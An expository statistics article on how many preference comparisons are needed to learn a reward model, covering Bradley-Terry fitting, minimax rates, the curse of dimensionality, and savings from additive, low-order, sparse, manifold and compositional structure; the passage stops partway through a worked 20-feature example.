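# How much data it takes to learn human preferences when features interact only in small groups

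## What does a reward model learn, and what is low-order structure?

A reward function scores how good an option is to a given group of people. A reward model is an estimate of that function from data, mostly people's choices between two options. Statisticians have fitted scores to such comparisons since the 1920s, at first to rank players in tournaments. AI developers now do the same for text, because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

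The number of choices needed to learn a reward function depends on how the properties of an option interact. If the value of each property can depend on every other property, the number of cases to cover grows very quickly as properties are added. It grows far more slowly if properties matter only one at a time, or in pairs or threes, which is called "low-order structure."

### From choices to a score

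A modeller first describes each option by d features, x = (x1, …, xd), rescaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Some features are named properties. *RLBFF* (2025), for example, bases training on yes-or-no properties drawn from people's written feedback, such as whether the information is accurate or the code readable. More often the features are the internal numbers that a language model computes from the text. In the default design described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer turns the language model's final internal state into a single score. The choice of features affects whether the score has interactions. A weighted sum of a language model's internal numbers has no interactions among those numbers, but it may be a complicated function of accuracy, length and tone.

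Giving each option its own score, without using features, works when there are few options and many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a public arena that ranks chatbots, with 130 models, more than 1.7 million comparisons, and over 26,000 matches per model on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Separate scores also provide no way to score a new response, whereas features make it possible to use comparisons between old responses to estimate its score.

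The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) minus r(B). When the rewards are equal, each option is chosen half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, A is chosen 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a two-point difference and 95% for three.

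Sun and colleagues show that this formula can be derived by assuming that every option has a true score, that each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and that the annotator always picks the option with the higher perceived score. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A Gaussian distribution gives a slightly different curve, the Thurstone model. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore includes an assumption about how noise in annotators' perceptions is distributed, as well as the assumption that options have true scores.

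Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten to every score does not affect them, and the constant cannot be learned from the data. For language models, the data leave more of the reward undetermined, because people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a short proof that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. This ambiguity does no harm if the aim is to pick the better response to a given prompt.

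The formula also cannot represent some preferences. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a fit to such choices approaches the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones, with the most weight on the pairs that appear most often in the data.

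The fitting itself is maximum likelihood: among the candidate functions, take the one that gives the observed choices the highest probability. In practice a computer minimises the sum, over all n recorded choices, of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose someone picks A. A candidate function that scores A one point above the alternative assigns that choice a probability of 0.73, so its loss is 0.31. One that scores A one point below has a loss of 1.31. The procedure amounts to ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, though r may be a large neural network instead of a weighted sum.

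Most projects fit a single reward model to the pooled choices of many annotators. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the resulting score depends on who took part and how the loss combines their choices, and there is no neutral "human preference" for it to recover.

A developer can use a fitted reward model to select outputs or to train the system that produces them. To select, the developer draws several outputs, scores each and keeps the best, which only requires the scores to rank the outputs correctly. To train, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert gives this as the last of three steps, after training a language model to follow instructions and fitting the reward model. Current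 systems vary this recipe. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) uses a reward model trained only on human preference data, but that model reads several responses side by side and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each as text, without the Bradley-Terry formula. The system also uses AI judges and checks that a program can run.

### What it means to need a lot of data

Let r be the true reward function and r̂ the estimate from n examples, both shifted to average zero to remove the additive constant that preference data can't determine. The error is the root-mean-square difference between r and r̂ over the range of options, and n is "enough data" when the error is below some chosen level e.

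An estimator that always returns the same function does wonderfully if that function happens to be the truth, so performance on one r means little. Minimax theory deals with this by fixing a class F of functions that the truth might belong to, and judging each estimator by its worst case in the class. The minimax risk is the worst-case error of the best possible estimator. In the symbols of the Carnegie Mellon course notes *Minimax Theory*, adapted to the letters used here,

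R(n) = inf over r̂ of sup over r in F of E ∫ (r̂(x) − r(x))² dx,

where "inf" runs over all methods of estimation, "sup" over all functions in the class, and E averages over the randomness of the data. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that brings this risk down to the target:

n(e) = min { n : R(n) ≤ e² }.

The simplest case is estimating one number from n measurements with noise of variance 1. The minimax risk in squared error is 1/n, so an error of 0.1 takes 100 measurements and an error of 0.01 takes 10,000. Learning a reward model requires more data because the unknown is a whole function, and the main question is how much more.

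That depends on the class F, and some restriction is unavoidable. If r can jump about arbitrarily, its value at one point tells you nothing about its value at the next. The usual restriction is smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. For one feature, r has smoothness s if

|r^(ℓ)(y) − r^(ℓ)(x)| ≤ L |y − x|^(s−ℓ) for all x and y,

where ℓ is the largest whole number below s, r^(ℓ) is the ℓ-th derivative and L is a fixed constant. With s = 1 the condition caps the slope: two nearby options must have nearby rewards. With s = 2 it caps how fast the slope itself can change. For several features the same condition applies to the partial derivatives. Smoothness makes learning possible, but with many features it does not make learning cheap, because d enters the exponent of the minimax rate.

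A minimax result concerns the hardest function in the class. People's actual reward function may be much easier to learn, and low order is one precise way it could be easier.

### Splitting a reward function by interaction

Two features interact when the effect of one on the reward depends on the value of the other. Accuracy and relevance plausibly interact, because making an answer more accurate is worth little if it answers the wrong question. Microsoft AI deliberately built an interaction into its training signal. In an audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke its safety policy still received reward-model scores of 3 or more, so a weighted sum could have let good writing make up for unsafe content. The developers instead gave every response that broke the policy the minimum reward, so quality affects the reward only when the response is safe.

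The functional ANOVA decomposition splits any reward function r into parts according to how many features act together. r is the sum of a constant, one part for each single feature, one for each pair, and so on up to a part that involves all d features, for 2^d parts in total. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, credits the version for functions on the unit cube to Hoeffding in 1948 and notes that Sobol' derived it in a different way in 1969. The constant is the average of r over all features. The part for one feature is the average of r over the other features, with that feature held fixed, minus the constant. The part for a pair is the average of r over the remaining features, with both held fixed, minus the constant and the two single-feature parts. Parts for larger groups are defined the same way.

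Take r = x1·x2 on the unit square, with x1 as accuracy and x2 as relevance.

- The average over the whole square is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- With x1 fixed, the average over x2 is x1/2. Subtracting 1/4 leaves (x1 − 1/2)/2.
- By symmetry the part for x2 is (x2 − 1/2)/2.
- What remains of x1·x2 after subtracting all three is (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2).

So

x1·x2 = 1/4 + (x1 − 1/2)/2 + (x2 − 1/2)/2 + (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2).

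When the features are independent, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of r. In this example, the two single-feature parts have variance 1/48 each and the interaction has variance 1/144, for a total of 7/144. The single-feature parts therefore account for six sevenths of the variance, even though the original formula is only a product.

An additive model is a sum of single-feature parts. Its best approximation to x1·x2 keeps the first three terms, which simplify to (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4, and drops the fourth. This approximation captures 86% of the variance, with a root-mean-square error of 1/12, or about 0.08. However, it ranks options by the sum of their features instead of the product, so it can misrank an option that is high on one feature and low on the other. For example, an answer with accuracy 0.9 and relevance 0.1 scores 0.25 on the approximation, ahead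 of an answer with 0.45 on both, which scores 0.20. Their true rewards are 0.09 and about 0.20, so the second answer should rank higher.

The order of interaction, m, is the largest number of features that appear together in any one part. Additive functions have m = 1, and x1·x2 has m = 2. A low-order function is a sum of K parts that each involve at most m features, with m usually two or three. With 20 features, the full decomposition has 1,048,576 parts. Keeping only the parts with at most two features leaves 211, and allowing three features leaves 1,351. Real functions are unlikely to have no interactions at all above a given order, so Owen also describes a less strict measure, the effective dimension, which is the lowest order at which the parts up to that order account for (typically) 99% of the variance. For x1·x2, the effective dimension is two.

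The value of m depends on the scale of the reward. For example, the logarithm of x1·x2 is log x1 + log x2, which has no interaction but ranks all options with positive features exactly as the product does. An additive function is therefore enough here if only the ranking matters. But taking the logarithm changes the choice probabilities, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a one-point difference in reward always gives the same odds.

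The decomposition also depends on which options are typical. Longer answers tend to contain more facts, and when features are correlated in this way, simple averaging no longer isolates the interactions. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by requiring each part to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. Under mild conditions the decomposition is still unique, but the variances of its parts no longer add up to the total variance.

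### Four kinds of simplicity

Low order is only one of several senses in which people call a preference "simple". A hotel score could add up 200 separate curves, one each for price, distance from the station, pillow firmness and so on. Its order would be one, the lowest there is, but all 200 features would matter, and the curves may follow no pattern that anyone could summarise.

Sparsity means that only a few of the candidate features, or of the candidate parts, matter. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of a buyer who chooses a smartphone by its price, camera and interface, and ignores everything else, including where it was made. Their mathematical model is a weighted sum, so it is both sparse and additive, but a reward can have one property without the other. For example, a reward that depends on 12 features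 out of 1,000 is sparse, but if those 12 all interact, its order is 12.

A population has low rank when its members' reward functions are all blends of a few shared functions. Suppose 10,000 readers each weigh the same two functions differently, one for a taste for brevity and one for a taste for thoroughness. The learner then needs only those two functions and a pair of weights per reader. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), by contrast, fits a separate reward function to each user's own choices. Fang and colleagues review a similar model, the mixture model, in which each choice comes from one of a few hidden sets of scores. Both the low-rank and mixture models leave less to learn because people share functions or sets of scores, but the shared functions could involve interactions of any order.

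A function has a short description length if a brief rule or program specifies it. Such a function can still be high-order, and parity is the standard example. Suppose an option has d yes-or-no features, and the reward is 1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and 0 otherwise. This rule fits in one sentence, but flipping any single feature always flips the reward. If the features are fair random bits, knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the reward. In that setting, functional ANOVA coincides with Fourier analysis, whose building blocks are exactly these parity functions, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) sets out. The parity reward therefore consists of a constant and a single part of order d. With d = 20, an additive or pairwise model would explain none of the reward's variance, however much data it had.

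So even if human values are simple, that does not by itself mean a reward model needs little data. Values might have a short description but involve many interactions between features, or they might be additive but need a very long description. For low-order methods, the narrower question is whether the function that people's choices reveal is simple enough to learn from the available data, and evidence can help answer it.

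## How many examples does it take to learn a smooth function of many features?

Suppose a modeller knows only that the reward function is smooth. The number of examples needed to learn it then grows exponentially with the number of features, whatever method the modeller uses. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out exactly how fast. For functions of d features with smoothness s, the squared error of the best possible method falls in proportion to

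n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

With one feature and s = 2, the exponent is −4/5, so ten times as much data reduces the squared error to about a sixth of its original value. With 20 features and the same s, the exponent is −1/6, so the same increase in data reduces the error only to about two-thirds.

In each example, a person sees an option x and reports a score equal to r(x) plus random noise. Using yes-or-no verdicts on single options instead does not change the rate, at least for the error at one point, as *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (Stone, 1980) showed. Comparisons between two options need separate treatment.

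### Where the rate comes from

For any number of features, *Nonparametric Estimation* (Han, 2015) proves that a particular method achieves the rate and that no method can achieve a better one.

For the first half, we divide the unit cube into cells of side h and estimate the reward in each cell by averaging the scores of the examples in it. This creates two errors.

- The reward varies within a cell, so the average can miss the true value at a given point by about h^s. The squared bias is therefore about h^(2s).
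- A cell has volume h^d, so about n·h^d examples land in it if the options are spread evenly. With noise of variance 1, their average has variance 1/(n·h^d).

Bigger cells mean more bias and less variance. Up to a constant factor, the total is smallest when the two are equal:

h^(2s) = 1/(n·h^d), so h = n^(−1/(2s+d)) and the squared error is about n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

With one feature, s = 1 and 1,000 examples, h is 0.1. There are ten cells with 100 examples each, and the squared bias and the variance are both about 0.01. With four features, there are 10,000 cells of the same width, so reaching the same accuracy takes a million examples.

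Plain averaging is good enough only up to s = 1, because it ignores the slope of the reward inside each cell. For smoother functions, the method fits a polynomial in each cell. With s = 2 the polynomial is linear, so only the reward's curvature causes bias.

The second half of the proof constructs reward functions that nobody could learn from so little data. Each function is zero except for one small bump in each cell, which points up or down according to a coin toss. Smoothness limits a bump of width h to a height of about h^s. The coin tosses are independent, so examples in one cell carry no information about the bump in another, and the learner has only n·h^d noisy scores to work out each sign. The average of those scores has a standard deviation of 1/√(n·h^d), which equals the height of the bump when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)). If the bump filled its cell evenly, the best possible guess at its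 sign would then be wrong 16% of the time.

So the learner gets a fixed fraction of the cells wrong, with a squared error of about h^(2s) on each. The total is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the same as in the first half, so this is the correct rate up to constants.

The bumps limit every method, including neural networks. According to *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023), deep networks match Stone's rate but don't avoid the problem without further assumptions. Even matching that rate wasn't easy to prove for networks trained in the usual way. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, shows that a specially designed network with more weights than examples, trained by gradient descent, comes arbitrarily close to Stone's exponent.

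### From the rate to a sample size

Setting the squared error equal to e², where e is the target error, and solving for n gives

n ≈ e^(−(2s+d)/s) = (1/e²) · (1/e)^(d/s).

The first factor, 1/e², is the number of examples it takes to estimate a single number. The second is the number of cells, and it is the only place where the number of features enters. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. For a target error of 0.1 and s = 2, each cell needs 100 examples:

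| Features (d) | Cells | Examples (n) | Growth in n if the target error halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 320 | 6 times |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 8 times |
| 5 | 320 | 32,000 | 23 times |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 million | 128 times |
| 20 | 10 billion | 1 trillion (10^12) | 4,096 times |

A million people who each scored 1,000 options a day would need almost three years to produce the trillion examples in the last row.

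These figures ignore constants, which can be very large. The most important is L, the cap on how sharply the reward can bend, which the table sets to 1. In general, the number of cells is (L/e)^(d/s). For 20 features, lowering L from 1 to 0.2 reduces the number of cells from ten billion to about a thousand, and the number of examples from a trillion to about 100,000. Other constants raise the requirement. For example, a plane in 20 features has 21 coefficients to estimate in every cell. The table therefore shows how the requirement grows, but it is a poor guide to how many examples a particular project would need.

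### What "worst case" means here

The lower bound means that for every method and every n, there is a smooth function on which the method does about this badly. That function can change with n. As data accumulate, bumps that were hard to detect become easy to detect, and the hard cases become functions with narrower and lower bumps.

The difficulty lies in not knowing which of very many functions is the true one. No single function is hard to learn, because a method that always returns that function needs no data. *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (Prasadan and Neykov, 2024) shows that, for a broad family of classes, the rate depends on the class's local metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of clearly different functions that fit into a small neighbourhood within the class. The error e settles where n·e² equals this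 entropy. For smooth functions the entropy is on the order of the number of cells, (1/e)^(d/s), and solving for n gives Stone's result again.

The functions used to prove the lower bound are also unusual. In the last row of the table, such a function has around ten billion bumps, and describing it takes ten billion yes-or-no facts, none of which helps predict any other. It would be strange if people's preferences looked like that, so there is reason to doubt that the worst case applies to them, though this doesn't show which simpler class they belong to.

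Image recognition can take far fewer examples than the worst-case formula requires. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, apply the formula to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the required sample is impractically large at any realistic smoothness. Yet the winner of the 2017 ImageNet challenge learned from about 1.2 million pictures, and its top five guesses missed the right label only 2.25% of the time. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression*, presume that prediction succeeds in such cases because the true function at least roughly satisfies some assumption stronger than smoothness.

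A reward function may be learnable because it has low order, meaning that its features interact only in small groups. In *Nonparametric Regression and White Noise Model*, Liu (2014) discusses Stone's 1982 paper and lists as an open question whether additive functions of d features can be learned as fast as functions of one feature. But a reward function could also be learnable because it is extremely smooth, because the options vary in only a few ways, or because it is built up from simple steps.

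### Smoothness that grows with the number of features

The exponent of the sample size depends on d and s only through the ratio d/s, so the curse of dimensionality disappears if s grows in proportion to d. Again ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 examples for any number of features when s = d, and about 10,000 when s = d/2.

Barron proved in 1994 that neural networks with one hidden layer achieve a squared error of about n^(−1/2), with no d in the exponent, when the function's Fourier transform satisfies a certain condition. This is consistent with Stone's theorem because, as Kohler points out, the condition basically requires the function to become smoother as d increases. Stone's rate is also n^(−1/2) when s = d/2.

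For a reward with 20 features, s = 10 means roughly ten bounded derivatives, with bounds that don't grow with d. Rewards with thresholds or kinks don't meet this condition. For example, Microsoft AI's rule of giving the minimum reward to any response that violates its safety policy creates a jump, so the reward doesn't even have s = 1. A reward that falls gradually as an answer gets longer or vaguer might be smooth enough, but it seems risky to assume this about people's preferences as a whole.

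A more selective assumption bounds the mixed derivatives, which measure how features act jointly. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* that this limits high-order interactions and reduces the curse of dimensionality, which makes it similar to assuming that features interact only in small groups. They add that it remains unclear whether very large networks, analysed by the size of their weights, can take advantage of this assumption.

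### Options that lie near a low-dimensional surface

A modeller may record 20 features of each answer even though the answers differ in only three independent ways. For instance, word count, number of sentences and reading time mostly rise and fall together. The options then lie on or near a curved surface inside the cube, called a manifold, whose dimension d₀ is smaller than d.

Only the variance step of the derivation changes. Because the examples are packed onto the surface, a neighbourhood of width h around a point on it now contains about n·h^(d₀) examples instead of n·h^d, so d₀ replaces every d in the rate. With 20 features, d₀ = 3, s = 2 and a target error of 0.1, the required sample size drops from a trillion to about 3,200. If there are only finitely many distinct options, d₀ is zero and the squared error falls as 1/n, however many features describe the options. This is consistent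 with Stone, whose proof assumes that the options spread over a region of full dimension.

This condition restricts the options, but the reward only has to be smooth. Nobody has to find the surface, either. Yang and Tokdar (2015), in *Minimax-Optimal Nonparametric Regression in High Dimensions*, report that several standard methods reach the faster rate without using d₀ or s as inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that deep networks reach it too, up to logarithmic factors, although the network's size in their proof depends on d₀ and s, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Their theorem requires the data to lie exactly on a smooth surface. Other work they review allows rougher shapes, or allows points near the surface if the function depends only on the closest point on it.

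Only data can show whether real options behave this way. Chen and colleagues argue that images come from a few underlying factors, such as shape and rotation, and that grammar restricts speech in a similar way. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure d₀. Yang and Tokdar warn that in many applications, such as gene expression, the assumption may be neither reasonable nor possible to check.

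The guarantee covers only the average error over options like those in the data. If a developer trains a language model to maximise a reward model's estimated reward, the language model's outputs may leave the surface, where the guarantee does not apply.

### Rewards built up from simple steps

Someone judging an answer might first combine accuracy and relevance into a sense of how useful it is, then combine clarity and tone into a sense of how readable it is, and finally weigh usefulness against readability. Each step has only two inputs, though the final score depends on all four features. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved that deep networks can learn such functions at a rate that depends on the steps. Write the reward as a chain of functions applied one after another, in which a given step has t inputs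 and smoothness s. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error falls as

n^(−2s*/(2s*+t))

for whichever step makes this slowest. The number of features d is gone from the exponent. The effective smoothness s* equals s unless some later step is rougher than s = 1, in which case s is multiplied by the smoothness of each such step. Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower bound, so no method does substantially better over the whole class.

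If every step has two inputs and smoothness s = 2, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, even if there are 20 features. This matches the two-feature row of the table. If the final score then passes through a square root, which has smoothness 1/2 near zero, the effective smoothness of the earlier steps drops from 2 to 1, and the same error takes about 10,000 examples.

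A function can avoid the curse of dimensionality this way even if its interactions are not low-order. The product of 20 features has an interaction of order 20, but it can be computed by multiplying two numbers at a time. Additive functions also have this structure, with a sum as the last step.

But the method has to be able to exploit the structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers functions that depend only on the sum of the features. Deep networks learn these at the rate for a single feature, while wavelet methods, which add up fixed local waves, can do no better than the rate for all d features.

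The theorem has several limitations when applied to an actual reward model. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that its constants, which depend on the number and sizes of the steps, may be large. Most of the network's weights must be zero, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains a rate governed by the largest number of inputs to any step, without requiring most weights to be zero. The training condition is harder to remove. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) observes that arguments of Schmidt-Hieber's kind give no guarantee for any practical algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent.

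Huang and colleagues extend the theory to networks with far more weights than examples, which is how developers build large models today. Their bound also replaces the total number of features with the number of inputs to each step, but it is much weaker. For a single step with two inputs and s = 2, it guarantees a squared error of order n^(−1/6), where the best possible rate is n^(−2/3). Ignoring constant factors, reaching a squared error of 0.01 (an error of 0.1) takes a trillion examples under their bound and a thousand at the best possible rate. Huang and colleagues don't know whether their bound is sharp, so the gap may come from the proof and not from the networks.

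Almost all functions that matter have this step-by-step structure, according to Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. They prove that any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time breaks down into a polynomial number of steps with a few inputs each. If human judgement is a computation of that kind, people's reward functions have this structure too.

However, a class this broad includes functions that are practically impossible to learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and others, which assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples of inputs and outputs. A moderate number of examples may be enough to identify the right function, but the computer search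 for it takes far too long. Danhofer and colleagues also show that learning becomes feasible with separate training data for each step. For a reward model, that would mean asking people how useful and how readable an answer is, as well as which answer they prefer.

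## How much data does low-order structure save?

In an additive reward function, each feature contributes separately, and the number of features drops out of the exponent. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved that the squared error for an additive function of d features falls at the same rate as for a function of one feature:

n^(−2s/(2s+1)).

With 20 features and s = 2, ten times as much data reduces the squared error to about a sixth of its previous value when the reward is additive, but only to two-thirds without any structure. If the reward isn't additive, the estimate approaches the closest additive function at the same fast rate, but more data can't remove the error due to the difference between that function and the true reward.

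The cell argument behind the general rate also explains this one. With four features and cells of width 0.1, a general function has 10,000 cells, each with its own unknown average. An additive function has only 40 unknowns, one for each of the ten intervals on each of its four curves. Each example helps estimate all four curves, because every option has a value on every feature. A thousand examples therefore provide about 100 per interval, but only about one for every ten cells.

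Estimating each curve involves the same bias and variance as estimating a function of a single feature, so the best interval width is the same, and the total squared error for d curves is about d·n^(−2s/(2s+1)). Scores within an interval also vary because the options differ on their other features. Fitting all the curves together accounts for that variation, whereas averaging scores one feature at a time would leave it in as extra noise.

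When features are independent, the errors in their different curves add up, but real features are rarely independent. Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes (2026) prove in *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* that d·n^(−2s/(2s+1)) is still the best possible rate for some kinds of dependent features, even if d grows with n (though more slowly than n^(2s/(2s+1))). They assume that the joint density of the features stays between two fixed positive numbers, however many features there are, which they call restrictive. This assumption fails if some combination of feature values never occurs, for example if no very short answer contains many facts.

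The learner may also not know how each feature is distributed. Ferrere and colleagues measure the smoothness of each curve after multiplying it by the density of its feature. Under this definition, unknown densities don't affect the rate if they are at least as smooth as these products. If the densities are rougher, learning is slower, and their smoothness sets the rate. This slowdown comes from how the paper defines smoothness, and not knowing the distribution doesn't always cause it.

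### Pairs and triples

Rewards with interactions follow the same pattern. When each part involves at most m features, the squared error falls as

n^(−2s/(2s+m)),

as Stone (1994) showed in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Multivariate Function Estimation*. The method fits a sum of products of splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), and the theorem also covers logistic regression. In terms of cells, each part now needs h^(−m) of them, and d affects only how many parts there are. With s = 2, ten times as much data reduces the squared error to 16% of its original value for additive functions, 22% for pairs and 27% for triples.

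No method can improve on this rate. Zhao and Yang (2023), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric location-scale models*, derive it from the metric entropy of the order-m class. When the number of features is fixed, this entropy is of the same order as the entropy of functions of only m features.

Zhao and Yang's theorem also covers noise that follows a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. The rate for estimating the median score is still the same, but the cell averages used above would fail, because averages of such scores don't converge however many there are. They prove the result with an estimator that is hard to implement, and they assume that the learner knows the shape of the noise distribution.

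When the noise is better behaved, practical methods such as the neural network in *SCAN* (2026) and the tree-based method in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) reach the best rate up to a logarithmic factor. The tree-based method doesn't require s or m to be specified beforehand.

As with rewards built up from simple steps, a high order doesn't always mean a slow rate. Zhao and Yang also prove the one-feature rate for functions that add up a few smooth curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features, even though these functions generally have interactions among all the features. Recording those weighted sums as features would make the reward additive.

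### Finding the features that matter

A modeller often has a long list of candidate features and doesn't know which ones people care about. Suppose the reward is additive and K of the d features matter. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, show that the squared error is at most on the order of

K·log(d)/n + K·n^(−2s/(2s+1)).

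The first term accounts for the data needed to find out which K features to use, and the second for the data needed to fit K curves. There are many ways to choose K features out of d, but the information needed to identify the right set depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about K·log(d/K). The lower bound has log(d/K) where the upper bound has log(d), so the two match as long as K is a small enough fraction of d. The upper bound assumes independent features.

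Suppose a reward is the sum of 12 curves, with 1,000 candidate features, s = 2 and 10,000 examples. Ignoring constants, finding the relevant features contributes 0.0083 to the squared error and fitting the curves contributes 0.0076. With a million candidates, the error from finding the features would double and the error from fitting the curves would stay the same. Irrelevant features therefore require little extra data, as long as the relevant ones don't interact much.

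Finding the features takes more data than fitting the curves when log(d) exceeds n^(1/(2s+1)). With 100,000 examples, that threshold is about 22,000 candidate features for s = 2 and about 36 for s = 4. Smoother curves take less data to fit, so finding the features accounts for a larger share of the data needed.

Exact sparsity is a strong assumption, since most features probably matter at least a little to someone. Yuan and Zhou (2015), in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in High Dimensional Additive Models*, allow every feature to matter, but require the sizes of the parts to fall off quickly. For some q between 0 and 1, the sum of the sizes raised to the power q must stay below a fixed bound. The j-th largest part is then at most about j^(−1/q), so with q = 1/2 the tenth largest is at most a hundredth of the cap on the largest. The best possible squared error is on the order of

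(log(d)/n)^(1−q/2) + n^(−2s/(2s+1)).

If s is at least 1/q − 1/2 (1.5 when q = 1/2), the first term always dominates. That term is also the best possible rate for a weighted sum whose weights fall off in the same way, so allowing arbitrary smooth curves in place of straight lines does not worsen the rate.

If s is below 1/q − 1/2, which term dominates depends on the number of features. With q = 1/4, s = 2 and a million examples, the term for finding the relevant features dominates when there are more than about 26 features, again ignoring constants. With fewer features, the rate is the same as if the learner already knew that only one particular feature mattered.

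These theorems limit the size of each part but not of the whole reward, which can grow with K. A reward on a scale from 1 to 5 has a fixed range, and Raskutti and colleagues show that this can make learning much faster. With s = 2 and K growing as n^(4/5), the worst-case error shrinks to zero only if the total is capped. The cap matters only once K is on the order of √n or more, or about a thousand parts for a million examples, so it makes little difference for an additive reward with a few dozen features.

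### When the parts differ

A realistic reward might combine several smooth single-feature curves with one rough interaction between three features. A single theorem by Yang and Tokdar covers both such mixtures and the search for the relevant features.

Let part k involve m_k features and have smoothness s_k. Let λ_k be its size, which caps both its values and its derivatives, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Write M for the sum of all the m_k, and m_min for the smallest of them. The cost of fitting the parts is

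A = Σ_k λ_k² · (√n·λ_k/σ)^(−4s_k/(2s_k+m_k)).

Once n is large enough, the minimax squared error is at least a constant times

A + (σ²·M/n)·log(d/M),

and at most another constant times

A + (σ²·M/n)·log(d/m_min).

The density of the options must be bounded everywhere and must stay above some positive number in a cube around the centre of the feature space. That rules out options that all lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

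The terms of A can be rewritten as λ_k²·(n·λ_k²/σ²)^(−2s_k/(2s_k+m_k)). Learning a part of size λ_k from n examples is as hard as learning a part of size one from n·λ_k²/σ² examples with unit noise. Halving a part's size therefore has the same effect as losing three quarters of the data for it, although errors in that part also matter less, which is why λ_k² appears in front. The remaining term is again the error added by having to find the features. It grows with M, the number of places to fill with features, but only logarithmically with the number of candidate features.

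As n grows, the part with the largest ratio m_k/s_k comes to dominate A, because its error falls most slowly. Suppose 19 single-feature parts have s = 2 and one three-feature part has s = 1, all of size one with unit noise. The three-feature part contributes about twice as much squared error as the other 19 combined with 10,000 examples, and 13 times as much as them with a million. A single complicated interaction can therefore account for most of the data needed, even if the rest of the reward is simple.

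The rate depends only on the ratio of smoothness s to the number of features in a part, so roughness can slow learning as much as interaction does. A single-feature part with s = 1 has the same rate as a two-feature part with s = 2. If the penalty people give for length has a sharp kink at some word limit, it could be as hard to learn as a smooth interaction between accuracy and relevance.

With K = 1, the theorem covers a reward that depends on m features in an arbitrary smooth way and ignores the others. The squared error is then on the order of

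λ²·(√n·λ/σ)^(−4s/(2s+m)) + (σ²·m/n)·log(d/m).

Sparsity replaces d with m in the exponent, but the m remaining features can still all interact with one another. Consider a reward that depends on 12 features out of 1,000, with s = 2, size one and unit noise. Reducing the second term to a squared error of 0.01 takes about 5,300 examples, while reducing the first term to the same level takes 100 million. If the same 12 features contributed additively, with a total variance of one, fitting them would take about 3,800 examples.

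For this reason, Yang and Tokdar conclude that sparsity alone helps only when very few features matter. For a fixed smoothness, the number of relevant features, m, has to grow more slowly than log(n). With a sum of small parts, m can grow as a power of n, and almost as fast as n itself if the sizes of the parts shrink quickly enough.

### An example with 20 features

To compare these cases, take d = 20, s = 2, a target error of e = 0.1 and unit noise. Let the reward have a total variance of one, spread equally over all parts of a given order, and treat the size λ_k of each part as its standard deviation. Then λ_k² = 1/K, and every part is present, so there is nothing to search for. The squared error simplifies to (n/K)^(−2s/(2s+m)), and setting it equal to e² gives

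n ≈ K·e^(−(2s+m)/s).

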